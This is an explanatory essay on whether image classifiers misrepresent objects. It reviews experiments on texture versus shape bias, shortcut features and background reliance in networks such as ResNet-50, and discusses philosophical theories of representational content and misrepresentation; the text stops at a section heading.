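# Do image classifiers misrepresent objects? Texture bias, shortcuts and non-robust features

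## What it would mean for an image classifier to misrepresent a category

An image classifier is a computer program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic with settings that a training program adjusts using many example pictures. They do well on standard tests, but researchers have found that a network can name an object correctly by relying on its surface texture, the background behind it, or patterns too faint for people to see. Deciding whether such a network misrepresents cats and buses or correctly represents something else requires both experiments and the philosophy of representation.

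In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) merged a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin. They used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one image and repaints it with the surface patterns of another, so the result has a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. ResNet-50, a widely used network, gave the skin alone a score of 81.4% for "Indian elephant" and the original cat photograph a score of 71.1% for "tabby cat". For the merged picture, its top label was "Indian elephant", at 63.9%. "Indri" (a kind of lemur) and "black swan" took almost all of the rest, which left about 0.1% for all other labels combined, including those for cats.

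Most people see a cat here, but it is not obvious what has gone wrong when a network labels it an elephant. No animal with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin was ever photographed, so the picture has no true label in the way an ordinary photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues told their participants that there was no right or wrong answer. The elephant skin also really is in the picture. The label may be false, or some state inside the network may be false. It is also possible that nothing inside the network is false, and that it correctly detected elephant skin when its designers had hoped it would detect something else.

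Researchers disagree about how well results from this odd picture apply to ordinary photographs. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found that a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed out of ordinary pictures. The cue a network favours when cues conflict may not be the one it depends on in ordinary photographs.

### How a classifier learns to give labels

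A digital picture is a grid of numbers. The network multiplies and adds these numbers to produce a layer of new numbers, then repeats the process on each new layer, often many times. The number a unit in a layer produces for a given picture is the unit's activation. Landau and Keren (2026) note in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that in a trained network, the early layers may respond to edges and the later ones to parts of objects.

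The last layer before the output works as a list of measurements. For each label the network takes a weighted sum of them, and the label with the highest score wins. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write this down for the simplest case, with two labels coded +1 and −1:

C(x) = sign( b + Σ w_f · f(x) )

Here x is the picture, each f(x) is one measurement of it, w_f is the weight on that measurement, and b is a constant.

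To find good weights, engineers collect pictures that people have labeled and define a loss, a number that goes up as the network's scores depart from those labels. The simplest loss in the same paper is the average of −y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)), where y is the human label. It is low when the weighted sum and the label have the same sign, and lower still when the sum is also far from zero. The training program repeatedly nudges all the weights, in every layer, in the direction that lowers the loss.

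During training, the classifier receives only the picture and its label. Nobody marks which pixels belong to the cat or explains why the label is "cat". Any feature that correlates with the label can be used to lower the loss, whatever it measures. Ilyas and colleagues argue that, for a classifier, a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural than any other equally predictive feature.

To test a trained network, engineers count how many pictures it labels correctly in a random portion held back from training. This catches a network that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that has picked up on a quirk of the whole collection, because the held-back pictures have the same quirk. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which every star sat at the top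 right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures from the same source, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned location. A rule based on shape would also have passed the original test, and so would a count of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The researchers write that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

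### What a network can pick up on

Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. Elephant skin is a texture, and so is a wall of bottles, but a single bottle is not. They define shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. A cat's shape therefore includes both its outline and the edges inside it.

A shortcut feature predicts the label in the training data, and in any test data from the same source, but stops doing so under conditions that matter to the user. In the standard example, most training photographs of cows contain grass. A network that responds to grass can then score well on "cow", but it will go wrong when the cow is on a beach. Textures can also be shortcut features, as location was in the toy case.

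Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label on average, that is, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above zero, where x is a picture, y is its label and E is the average over pictures. The feature is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an opponent has made the most damaging small change allowed to each picture, that is, if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above zero, where δ ranges over the allowed changes. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, a ripple in the pixels, too faint for people to see, might be more common in photographs of dogs than in photographs of cats. It would help predict "dog" on ordinary pictures, but an equally faint change could erase it from a picture of a dog or add it to a picture of a cat.

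An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a network change its label, though people see no difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the name. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), gives the best-known case, in which a network labels a panda correctly but labels it a gibbon after an imperceptible change to the picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes the change as a very small distance ‖x − x̃‖ between the original and altered pictures.

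These last two terms are easy to confuse because changing non-robust features is one way to make an adversarial example, but there are other ways. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses "adversarial bugs" only for altered images that exploit a weakness in one particular set of weights, without adding or removing any feature of the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist.

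### Vehicle, content and correctness condition

In machine learning, "representation" means almost any internal encoding that a model can operate on. Philosophers, as Landau and Keren explain, usually also require that the encoding track something in the world and play the right kind of role in the system.

The vehicle of a representation is the physical state that does the representing, such as the activation of a unit or a direction in a layer's activation space (a particular mixture of the activations in that layer). The content is what the vehicle represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the land is the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay by a philosopher on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI researchers use the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a unit inside the network and sometimes a property of the picture,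 such as a floppy ear. Keeping "feature" for the property of the picture is clearer. The essay also raises a good question about content, which is whether a vision model represents dogs or "just" fluffy looking things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* compares "content", in the sense used here, with the contents of a newspaper, as opposed to the contents of a bucket. What a newspaper story conveys can be accurate or inaccurate, so content in this sense has a correctness condition, which is whatever must be true of the image or scene for the representation to be accurate. The philosopher Egan, discussing Nicholas Shea's theory of representation, describes a representation as a vehicle "with a content or correctness condition". A vehicle misrepresents when it is active and its correctness condition is not met.

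Misrepresentation is much harder to detect in an image classifier than in a sentence. The sentence "that animal is a cat" has a subject that picks something out and a predicate that attributes a property to it. Anyone who knows the language can work out from those parts what would make the sentence true. An activation of 7.3 in one of a classifier's units has no such parts. It might mean that there is an elephant in the scene, that some surface has an elephant's texture, or only that people would call this picture an elephant, and we can't tell which by examining the number more closely.

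Knowing which concepts are active in a system is also not enough to tell what it represents. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Chalmers allows that states that aren't sentence-like can also be true or false. A mouse's map-like representation of places can be accurate or not, and even a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is now 60 degrees. A network's activations may well have correctness conditions too, but something other than their form has to supply them. Theories of content disagree about what that is. The main candidates are the state's causes, the training that shaped it, how the rest of the system uses it, and how people interpret it.

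### Two readings of the same state

Suppose grass in a picture activates an internal state of a network, and that state raises the score for "cow". On the category reading, the state represents the object category, so it means "cow" and is wrong whenever it is active and there is no cow. On the feature reading, the state represents whatever activates it, so it means "grass" and is accurate whenever there is grass.

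| Picture | State | Category reading: "cow" | Feature reading: "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a meadow | Active | Accurate | Accurate |
| Car park | Inactive | Nothing to report | Nothing to report |
| Empty meadow | Active | Misrepresents | Accurate |
| Cow on a beach | Inactive | Misses the cow | Nothing to report |

If 95 of every 100 meadow pictures in a collection contain a cow, the readings differ on five of those 100. Ordinary accuracy figures therefore can't be used to tell which reading is right, which is why so many experiments separate the object from the feature. Pictures like those in the last two rows do occur in practice. In their paper on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues mention a cow on a beach that a network fails to classify, and a green, hilly landscape with no animals that might be labelled "herd of grazing sheep".

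The merged cat is the same kind of case as the empty meadow. The picture contains no elephant, so a state misrepresents it if the state means "elephant" but represents it correctly if the state means "elephant skin".

People chose the labels, and every step of training pulled the network's scores towards them, which favours the category reading. But training adjusted the weights through whatever measurements happened to correlate with the label, which favours the feature reading. Different parts of a network may also call for different readings. The feature reading seems to fit a middle-layer unit that responds to grey wrinkled surfaces, whereas the final score for "Indian elephant" is a better candidate for the category reading because it is trained only to match a human label.

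Some other possible contents are close to the feature reading and easy to overlook. Buckner repeats the remark that a cloud may look like a dog without looking like it *is* a dog. A state that tracked how things look in this sense would not misrepresent the merged cat, which does look like an elephant in one respect.

### A wrong label and a misrepresentation

The label "Indian elephant" means what English speakers use it to mean, so it is false under a photograph of a tabby, whatever happens inside the network. The network could be wrong in the same way as a thermometer with a misprinted scale, whose mercury stands at the right height beside the wrong number. A state that means "elephant skin" could be accurately active, and the last set of weights could turn it into the label "Indian elephant". The mistake would then lie in the step from skin to animal, and no state before that step would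 misrepresent anything.

A classifier can also give the right label while misrepresenting the object internally. For example, a photograph of a cat might activate a state that means "dog", while other states outweigh it and the classifier still outputs "cat".

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) imagines a network whose workings closely but imperfectly match those of a simple circuit, and which gives the wrong label because an internal state treats two inputs as the same. The paper argues that it is natural to call this misrepresentation, and perhaps to use it to explain the wrong label. That seems right, but only if we already accept that the circuit describes what the state should stand for. Otherwise, the mismatch could mean that the circuit was the wrong description of the network.

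### Information, use and function

Experiments on a network's internal states can help answer three separate questions: what information a state carries, whether the network uses that information, and what the state is for.

A state carries information about something when the two vary together. In ordinary photographs, a state that varies with elephant skin also varies with the presence of elephants, so it carries information about both, and information alone does not determine which one it represents. Nor does information alone explain how a state could misrepresent something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person wearing prismatic glasses that flip the view. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to say that the visual system has misrepresented where the object is. Yet the wearer's internal states vary with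 the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so they carry just as much information about it.

A network uses an internal state only if that state causally affects the output. A state can hold relevant information in a form that later layers could easily read and still have no effect. The direct test is to alter the state and see whether the label changes. Altering the image shows which features affect the label, but not which internal states carry the effect.

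A state's function is the hardest of the three to establish by experiment. Baker and colleagues ask the reader to suppose that a brain area involved in seeing faces responds in exactly the same way to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged only by the information it carries, the area represents "face or face-like object" and never makes a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If the area's task is to identify other people, however, its response to the outlet is an error. Whether the area misrepresents the outlet therefore depends on its task, which the theorist has assumed in this example.

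Some researchers therefore count a state as a representation only if it can be wrong. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation from Harding (2023) and states, "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses criteria close to the first two but treats the third as unnecessary, because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. On either view, a researcher who has shown that a state carries information and that the network uses it may still not know when the state is wrong.

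Suppose that the small network trained on stars and moons has a state that is active when the shape sits at the top right or bottom left. Throughout training, that state varied equally with location and with whether the shape was a star. The fall to random guessing is good evidence that the network used location. The state's function is harder to determine. The designers wanted a star detector, and training preserved the state because it helped to label stars correctly, but it always did so by responding to position. When a moon appears at the top right, the state is wrong if it means "star" and right if it means "top right or bottom left". The training pictures are consistent with both meanings, because no moon ever appeared there.

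## Experiments that set texture against shape or remove one of them

In ordinary photographs, an elephant's skin and outline nearly always appear together, like the stars and their corners in the toy example. To find out which of the two a network uses, researchers have to separate them. Some make pictures in which texture and shape point to different categories, and record which one the network's label matches. Others remove texture or shape and measure how far accuracy falls. These methods have given seemingly contradictory results, even for the same network, ResNet-50.

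### Pictures in which texture and shape disagree

Geirhos and colleagues began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures. Both sets covered 16 categories: animals (cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants), vehicles (cars, trucks, bicycles, boats and airplanes) and everyday objects (chairs, ovens, clocks, bottles, knives and keyboards). For an animal, the texture was usually a close-up of its skin or fur. A clock has no such surface, so for man-made objects the researchers used pictures of many copies of the object together, such as a shop display of clocks. They kept only photographs that all four networks in the study labelled correctly. Otherwise a network could have missed a texture in the merged picture just because it could not recognise that texture on its own.

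The style transfer program merges two pictures with the help of another trained network. From the object photograph it records the activations in one of that network's deeper layers, which preserve roughly what is where. From the texture photograph it records which units tend to be active together. If F_ik is the activation of unit i at position k in the picture, the program computes

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

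for every pair of units i and j. The sum runs over all positions, so G stays much the same if the pattern moves around the picture. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its activations resemble those of the object photograph and its values of G resemble those of the texture photograph. The researchers made five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all. They left out of the analysis the 80 in which shape and texture came from the same category.

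Ten people sorted these pictures in a dark cabin. On each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the picture for 200 milliseconds, and then a patch of visual noise for another 200. The noise was meant to limit feedback within the visual system, because the networks have no such feedback. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The four networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted under 1,000 labels. The researchers matched each label to one of the 16 categories, so "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

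The measure that came out of this experiment, usually called shape bias, is

shape bias = S / (S + T)

where S is the number of pictures that a viewer put in the shape category and T the number that the viewer put in the texture category. People scored 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%, so all four networks went with the texture more often than with the shape. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar texture bias in deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in one that had learned from a different collection, Open Images.

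Two more groups of ten people saw the same pictures, one told to ignore texture and the other to ignore shape. The first group answered almost exactly as the original group had. The second still showed a substantial shape bias, which suggests that people find it very hard to disregard an outline.

Geirhos and colleagues had also tested simpler pictures in which shape and texture did not conflict. Networks and people did equally well on greyscale photographs, but the networks did much worse on black silhouettes and worse still on line drawings. The researchers were cautious about treating this as more evidence of texture bias, because the networks had not been trained on line drawings and might have failed because the pictures were unfamiliar. The merged pictures were meant to avoid this problem by keeping their statistics closer to those of a photograph.

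### Answers that match neither cue

The shape-bias score is the number of shape answers divided by the number of answers that match either shape or texture, so it ignores answers that match neither. Suppose a network is shown 1,000 conflict pictures and gives 200 shape answers, 600 texture answers and 200 others. Its score is 200/800, or 25%. A second network that gives 50 shape answers, 150 texture answers and 800 others also scores 25% (50/200), although its answers match a cue in only a fifth of the pictures, compared with four fifths for the first network. The score can also rise without the network getting any better at handling shape. If the first network's texture answers fell to 200 and its shape answers stayed at 200, its score would double to 50%.

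Answers that match neither cue are very common. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, which, like ResNet-50, slide small filters across the picture. When the networks could use all their labels, they named the shape in 4% of the conflict pictures on average and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. When the researchers allowed only a preselected set of labels, the averages were 20% for shape and 30% for texture. By the formula, these averages give a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the preselected set, for the same networks and pictures.

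Kim and colleagues also stored the numbers in ResNets with less and less precision, from 32 bits down to 2, which damages a network's ability to recognise anything. Shape bias on the conflict pictures rose as accuracy fell, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a network is better at recognising shapes.

The original difference between people and networks still holds, because a gap between 96% and 22% is too large to be an artifact of the division used to calculate the score. But the score is a poor guide to smaller differences, and it can't be used to judge how well a network represents shape.

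### Changing the bias by changing the training pictures

If texture is enough to predict the label, training does little to make a network depend on anything else. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation by making texture useless for predicting the label. They repainted every picture in ImageNet in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, and called the result Stylized-ImageNet. A repainted lemur keeps its shape but takes its texture from the painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% when trained on the original ImageNet. The training and test pictures were made with different style transfer methods, so the network had not just learned the peculiarities of one method.

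The retrained network also did fairly well on ordinary photographs, with the right label among its top five 82.6% of the time. The standard ResNet-50's top five included the right label for 92.9% of ordinary photographs, but for only 16.4% of the repainted pictures. A network trained on both sets and then further trained on ordinary ImageNet slightly beat the standard network on ordinary photographs, with its top label correct 76.7% of the time compared with 76.1%. All these networks had the same design, so Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from the training data, not the design.

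Later work supports the emphasis on training. Burgert and colleagues cite Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) for the finding that changing the training pictures shifts the bias more than changing the network's design does. In a recent example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) collected measurements of how human eyesight matures between birth and the age of 25 and degraded the training pictures to match. The pictures began blurred, almost colourless and missing their fainter contrasts, and gradually became sharp and vivid. In one version, each pass through the training pictures stood for two months of life.

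A ResNet-50 trained normally on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images, had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the childhood schedule raised these to 0.70 and 65.0%. A harsher version reached a shape bias of 0.90, close to the human range, and a version in between reached 0.83 but lost about four points of accuracy. Shape bias was lower when the researchers shuffled the order of the same degradations.

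Most earlier work of this kind focused on blur. Lu and colleagues tested each ingredient separately and found that blur alone raised shape bias only to 0.41, while limited contrast alone raised it to 0.73. To limit contrast, their program splits a picture into waves of different widths and deletes those weaker than a cutoff, which falls as the simulated child grows up. The strong, wide waves left by the early cutoff mostly carry the object's overall form. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so the exact values deserve some caution, but the gap between contrast and blur is large.

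### Objections to the conflict pictures

Burgert and colleagues accept that networks give texture answers to these pictures. They dispute the explanation, and they give three reasons for doing so.

Style transfer carries over colour and small pieces of shape, such as contours and corners, along with texture. Burgert and colleagues show an image of a boat merged with a chair texture, in which parts of chairs remain visible. This is to be expected when the "texture" of a man-made object is a photograph of many such objects. A network that outputs "chair" may be responding to the legs and backs of chairs. Kim and colleagues found the same leakage by comparing how well networks did in each category on the conflict pictures and on pure outlines. Success with the supposed texture was partly correlated with success on shape.

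The texture also covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all over a picture, so they collect more evidence for the texture category. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested this with a version of the conflict pictures in which the texture stays inside the object's outline and the background is masked out. Shape bias rose substantially across the 86 networks in their study. For ordinary networks the rise was about as large as the gain from training on stylised pictures. The rise came from showing less texture, since the networks' handling of shape had not changed. Geirhos and colleagues had also found a weaker texture bias when they cut textures out along the silhouettes of other objects. They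 thought those pictures were harder to interpret, because a cut-out does not separate texture from shape as cleanly.

The last objection is that the human participants may have been nudged towards shape because they answered by clicking on silhouette icons. The control groups given different instructions don't rule this out, because they clicked on the same icons. Burgert and colleagues replaced the icons with written names in their own study, but they did not show anyone conflict pictures. The size of the effect is therefore unknown, though it would have to be very large to account for a human score of 96%.

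### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert and colleagues propose measuring how much a network relies on each kind of information. They start with a picture that the network labels correctly, weaken one kind of information in it and check whether the network still labels the picture correctly. If the network depends on texture, smoothing the texture away should greatly reduce its accuracy.

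They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of a similar colour. This smooths out fur and bark but keeps strong edges. They disrupted shape by cutting the picture into a grid of squares and shuffling them. Shuffling nine large squares breaks up the overall outline but leaves many parts whole, while shuffling 36 smaller squares breaks up the parts as well. They removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale. Twenty people and a dozen networks then sorted 800 pictures from 16 categories, and nobody saw the same picture in more than one version.

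The table gives the accuracy that each viewer kept, as a percentage of its accuracy on the untouched pictures.

| Viewer | Texture smoothed | Nine squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 85.9 |
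| Vision transformer (ViT) | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was removed and nearly three quarters when object parts were scrambled. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape, the form of parts such as an ear or a wheel, and that the tests with conflict pictures had made this look like a dependence on texture. The same design came much closer to people when trained with the newer method, which uses more varied alterations to the training pictures and a longer schedule. CLIP, which learned by matching 400 million pictures to their captions, came closest. But two newer networks, MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet, lost even more accuracy than the standard ResNet-50 when the 36 squares were shuffled.

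The 80% and the 28% are hard to compare because the two treatments were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues measured what each one does to a picture, using nearly the same settings as in the main experiment. The bilateral filter left about 52% of the fine variation they used as an index of texture, and the network kept 80% of its accuracy. Shuffling 36 squares left only about 18% of the edge structure they used as an index of shape, and the network kept 28%. Stronger smoothing would have made the comparison fairer, but the filters that removed more texture also destroyed much more of the shape.

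Shuffling also adds false edges where the squares meet. To measure their effect, the researchers drew the seams of a shuffled picture on top of the unshuffled original. With an eight-by-eight grid, the lines alone brought the standard ResNet-50 down to 54%, while real shuffling brought it down to 7%. The scrambling clearly matters, but the lines cause a good part of the damage at that grid size. Burgert and colleagues list among their limitations that no filter removes a cue completely and that every filter leaves marks of its own. They add that some newer networks had seen similar alterations during training, such as pictures with blocks missing, which may have prepared them for the test.

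The choice of pictures also affects the result. Most of the 800 were those a ResNet-50 had labelled most confidently, and such pictures may contain several good cues at once. Over all 1,000 ImageNet labels, the average accuracy kept was 62% when texture was smoothed and 24% when 36 squares were shuffled. This is a heavier dependence on texture than the headline figure suggests, though local shape still mattered more for 88% of the labels. Understandably, the exceptions included zebras, spiders' webs, stone walls and guacamole, for which accuracy held up unusually well after shuffling.

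Tests that weakened two cues at once gave some further evidence for the local-shape account. Networks trained on ImageNet and then on smaller photograph collections did best when only shape remained, less well with only texture, and very badly with only colour. Together, these tests make it hard to believe that ResNet-50 recognises ordinary objects by texture alone. They do not establish the stronger claim in the paper's title, that such networks "are not biased towards texture", because they did not measure which cue the networks follow when texture and shape disagree.

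The ranking was different for other kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same design from scratch on medical images and aerial photographs. Removing colour badly hurt performance on most of the medical collections, which include stained tissue, blood cells and skin lesions. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already greyscale. Smoothing the texture hurt performance far more on the aerial photographs than on pictures of everyday objects.

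Many aerial categories, such as farmland and residential areas, are partly defined by a repeating pattern. Someone teaching a person to recognise farmland from the air would point to the stripes, because the surface pattern is a large part of what makes something farmland in an aerial image. For such categories, the category reading and the feature reading differ much less than they do for elephants.

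### Small patches and the arrangement of parts

In 2019, Brendel and Bethge explored how little of an object a network needs to process at once, using modified versions of ResNet-50 called BagNets. Each internal unit in a BagNet receives input from only a small square of the 224-by-224-pixel picture, at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The network adds up the evidence from all the squares, so it cannot use the arrangement of distant parts.

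Geirhos and colleagues report how often BagNets ranked the correct ImageNet label among their top five. The figure was 70.0% for networks limited to 9-pixel squares, 80.3% for 17-pixel squares and 86.4% for 33-pixel squares, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network could therefore do quite well on the field's standard test without using an object's overall shape. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, the smallest BagNet reached only 10.0% on it, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

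BagNets show only that a network can classify images from small patches, though they are often taken as evidence for texture bias. An ordinary ResNet-50 has access to larger regions of the image and may use them. A 33-pixel square is also large enough to contain an eye or a beak in many photographs, and these parts have their own shapes. Local features are therefore not the same as texture, and Geirhos and Burgert disagree partly about which of the two the networks use. If ResNet-50 only counted patches 9 pixels wide, shuffling 36 squares should have reduced its accuracy less than it did, because each square is about 37 pixels wide and most of the patches would have stayed intact.

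Doshi and colleagues devised a test that a classifier cannot pass by looking only at small patches. They made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces, which show a wolf in one order, for example, and an elephant in another. They made each pair with a diffusion model, a program that creates a picture to match a written description by removing noise step by step. At each step, the program computed one correction towards "wolf" with the pieces in the first order and another towards "elephant" with the pieces rearranged, then applied both.

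The 72 pairs cover nine kinds of animal. A pair counts as correct only if the network classifies both pictures correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 1.2% of the time (1 in 81). Because both pictures in a pair contain the same pieces, any difference in the label has to come from how the pieces are arranged, and a network cannot raise its score by being worse at recognizing texture.

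The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. They could see the joins between neighbouring pieces, so their low scores suggest that a network can't do well by using the joins alone. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and the best networks came close to people. Two vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other, scored very differently on the anagrams despite having almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). The one trained on labels alone scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, which was trained on captions, scored 77.8%.

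Training on stylised pictures greatly increased shape bias but barely changed the anagram score. The well-known jump in shape bias from 22% to 81% therefore probably reflects a weaker response to texture much more than a greater sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together. Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different test, in which elements of a natural scene are arranged to form a hidden shape. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures identified the hidden shape 14.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary one and 36.2% for a network trained on the harshest version of the childhood schedule.

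Doshi and colleagues also tested whether a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces produced more similar activations inside the networks than two wolves made of different pieces. In ResNet-50, the wolf and elephant were more similar at every layer. In EVA-CLIP, another network trained with captions, they were more similar in the early layers, but by the final layers sharing pieces made no difference and the two wolves were more similar.

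### Separate pictures for each cue

Kim and colleagues tried to measure preference without using merged pictures. Their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten that are easy to recognise by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each image contains only one of the two cues. People agreed about what the images showed far more often than they did with the merged pictures, especially for texture, where a standard index of agreement (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) rose from 0.29 to 0.80.

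They also replaced the count of correct answers with a measure based on rank. If the right label is in place r on the network's full list, the picture scores 1/r, so second place scores 1/2. The average score over the shape pictures is the network's sensitivity to shape, and sensitivity to texture is calculated the same way. Preference is one sensitivity divided by the sum of both, but the separate values remain available. In the damaged ResNets described above, both sensitivities fell as precision was reduced, as expected.

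On this benchmark the standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues take this as agreement with Burgert's result, but it is weaker support than it seems. They picked categories that both people and networks could recognise from a single cue, and aimed for texture and shape pictures of similar difficulty, so an ordinary network was likely to score near the middle anyway. The benchmark also tests the two cues on different objects, such as strawberries for texture and hourglasses for shape, so no picture forces a choice between texture and shape for the same object.

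In earlier tests on the conflict pictures, training a network to withstand adversarial examples raised shape bias more than methods aimed directly at shape did. On REFINED-BIAS, it had no significant effect on the preference between shape and texture, and Doshi and colleagues found that it did not improve the anagram score either. Kim and colleagues also found that, among 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, those more sensitive to shape tended to be more accurate, as did those more sensitive to texture, so the two cues do not have to compete.

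### Networks trained with language

Networks that learn from captions do well on nearly all of these tests. CLIP was almost level with people in Burgert's experiment, SigLIP was among the best at anagrams, and Kim and colleagues found a clear shape preference in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. Captions describe pictures in ordinary words, which may push a network towards the properties that people talk about. But networks can also do well without captions. DINOv2, a family of networks trained on pictures without labels or captions, also showed a shape preference, and one member solved 61% of the anagrams.

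CLIP networks did much worse on the hidden-shape test, finding the shape only about 16% of the time. Lu and colleagues also tested three chat systems that accept pictures, telling them to look for the shape. GPT-4o succeeded in 15.2% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2% and Llama 4 Scout in 12.5%. Much stronger systems have since superseded all three, so little can be inferred from these results about the newest models. The results do show that a network can perform like a human on one test of shape and fail another. Recognizing a dog in a scrambled photograph is a different skill from noticing that some houses and trees form the outline of a dog.

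### Whether a texture answer is a mistake

Geirhos and colleagues counted an answer to a conflict picture as correct if it matched either the shape or the texture. A network that sees a cat shape with elephant texture and answers "elephant" is therefore correct by their scoring, and their finding is that it answers by texture, which people seldom do. Accepting either answer was sensible because the pictures have no true label. Nearly everyone says "cat", but that makes "cat" the true category only if human agreement determines the category.

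Some texture answers are even easier to defend. When a network labels an airplane "clock" and the airplane's surface comes from a shop display of clocks, recognisable bits of clock may appear all over the picture. A state that meant "clock" might then be accurate, or nearly so, even on the category reading.

The scrambled photographs and the anagrams are better places to look for mistakes because they have right answers. The scrambled dog was a photograph of a dog before its squares were shuffled, and people can see the wolf in the wolf picture. When ResNet-50 mislabels one of these images, the label is false, but that doesn't settle whether any state inside the network is false. The comparison of activations gives a clue. The activations in ResNet-50's final layers depended more on the pieces than on the animal, which fits the feature reading. Those in EVA-CLIP's final layers depended on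 the animal whatever the pieces were, as a state that means "wolf" should. The two networks would give the same label to most ordinary photographs of wolves, so the right reading may differ between networks that agree on nearly all ordinary images. But the comparison takes all the activations in a layer together, so it does not show what any single unit or direction represents.

ResNet-50's low shape bias is compatible with its resistance to smoothing. Texture and shape agree in ordinary photographs, and a network that follows skin texture when the two conflict may still recognise an animal well from shape features, such as its ears, when smoothing removes the texture.

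This is a problem for the simplest version of the feature reading. If a state in the network responds to both elephant skin and elephant ears, then "elephant skin" is too narrow to be its content. On the feature reading, the content would have to be "skin or ears", with trunks and outlines added as further experiments revealed them. The obvious thing these features share is that elephants have them, which supports the category reading. But the accuracy figures don't show that any one state responds to all of them. Skin might activate one state and ears another, each with its own narrow content, and the network might combine the two only in the final weighted sum that produces the score for "Indian elephant".

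## Experiments that change the background behind an object

A photograph of a cow on a beach shows a cow, so a classifier that labels it as another animal, or as containing no cow, is wrong. People could reasonably disagree about the right label for the merged cat and elephant. Experiments with backgrounds avoid that dispute, so they test misrepresentation more directly. It is still unclear where in the network the error arises, and whether the background was reasonable to rely on.

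In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial labelling service. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in an Alpine pasture. For two pictures of cows by the sea, the top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow", though "mammal" appeared for one of them. The missing label does not mean that the service classified the pictures as containing no cow.

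### Animals photographed in new places

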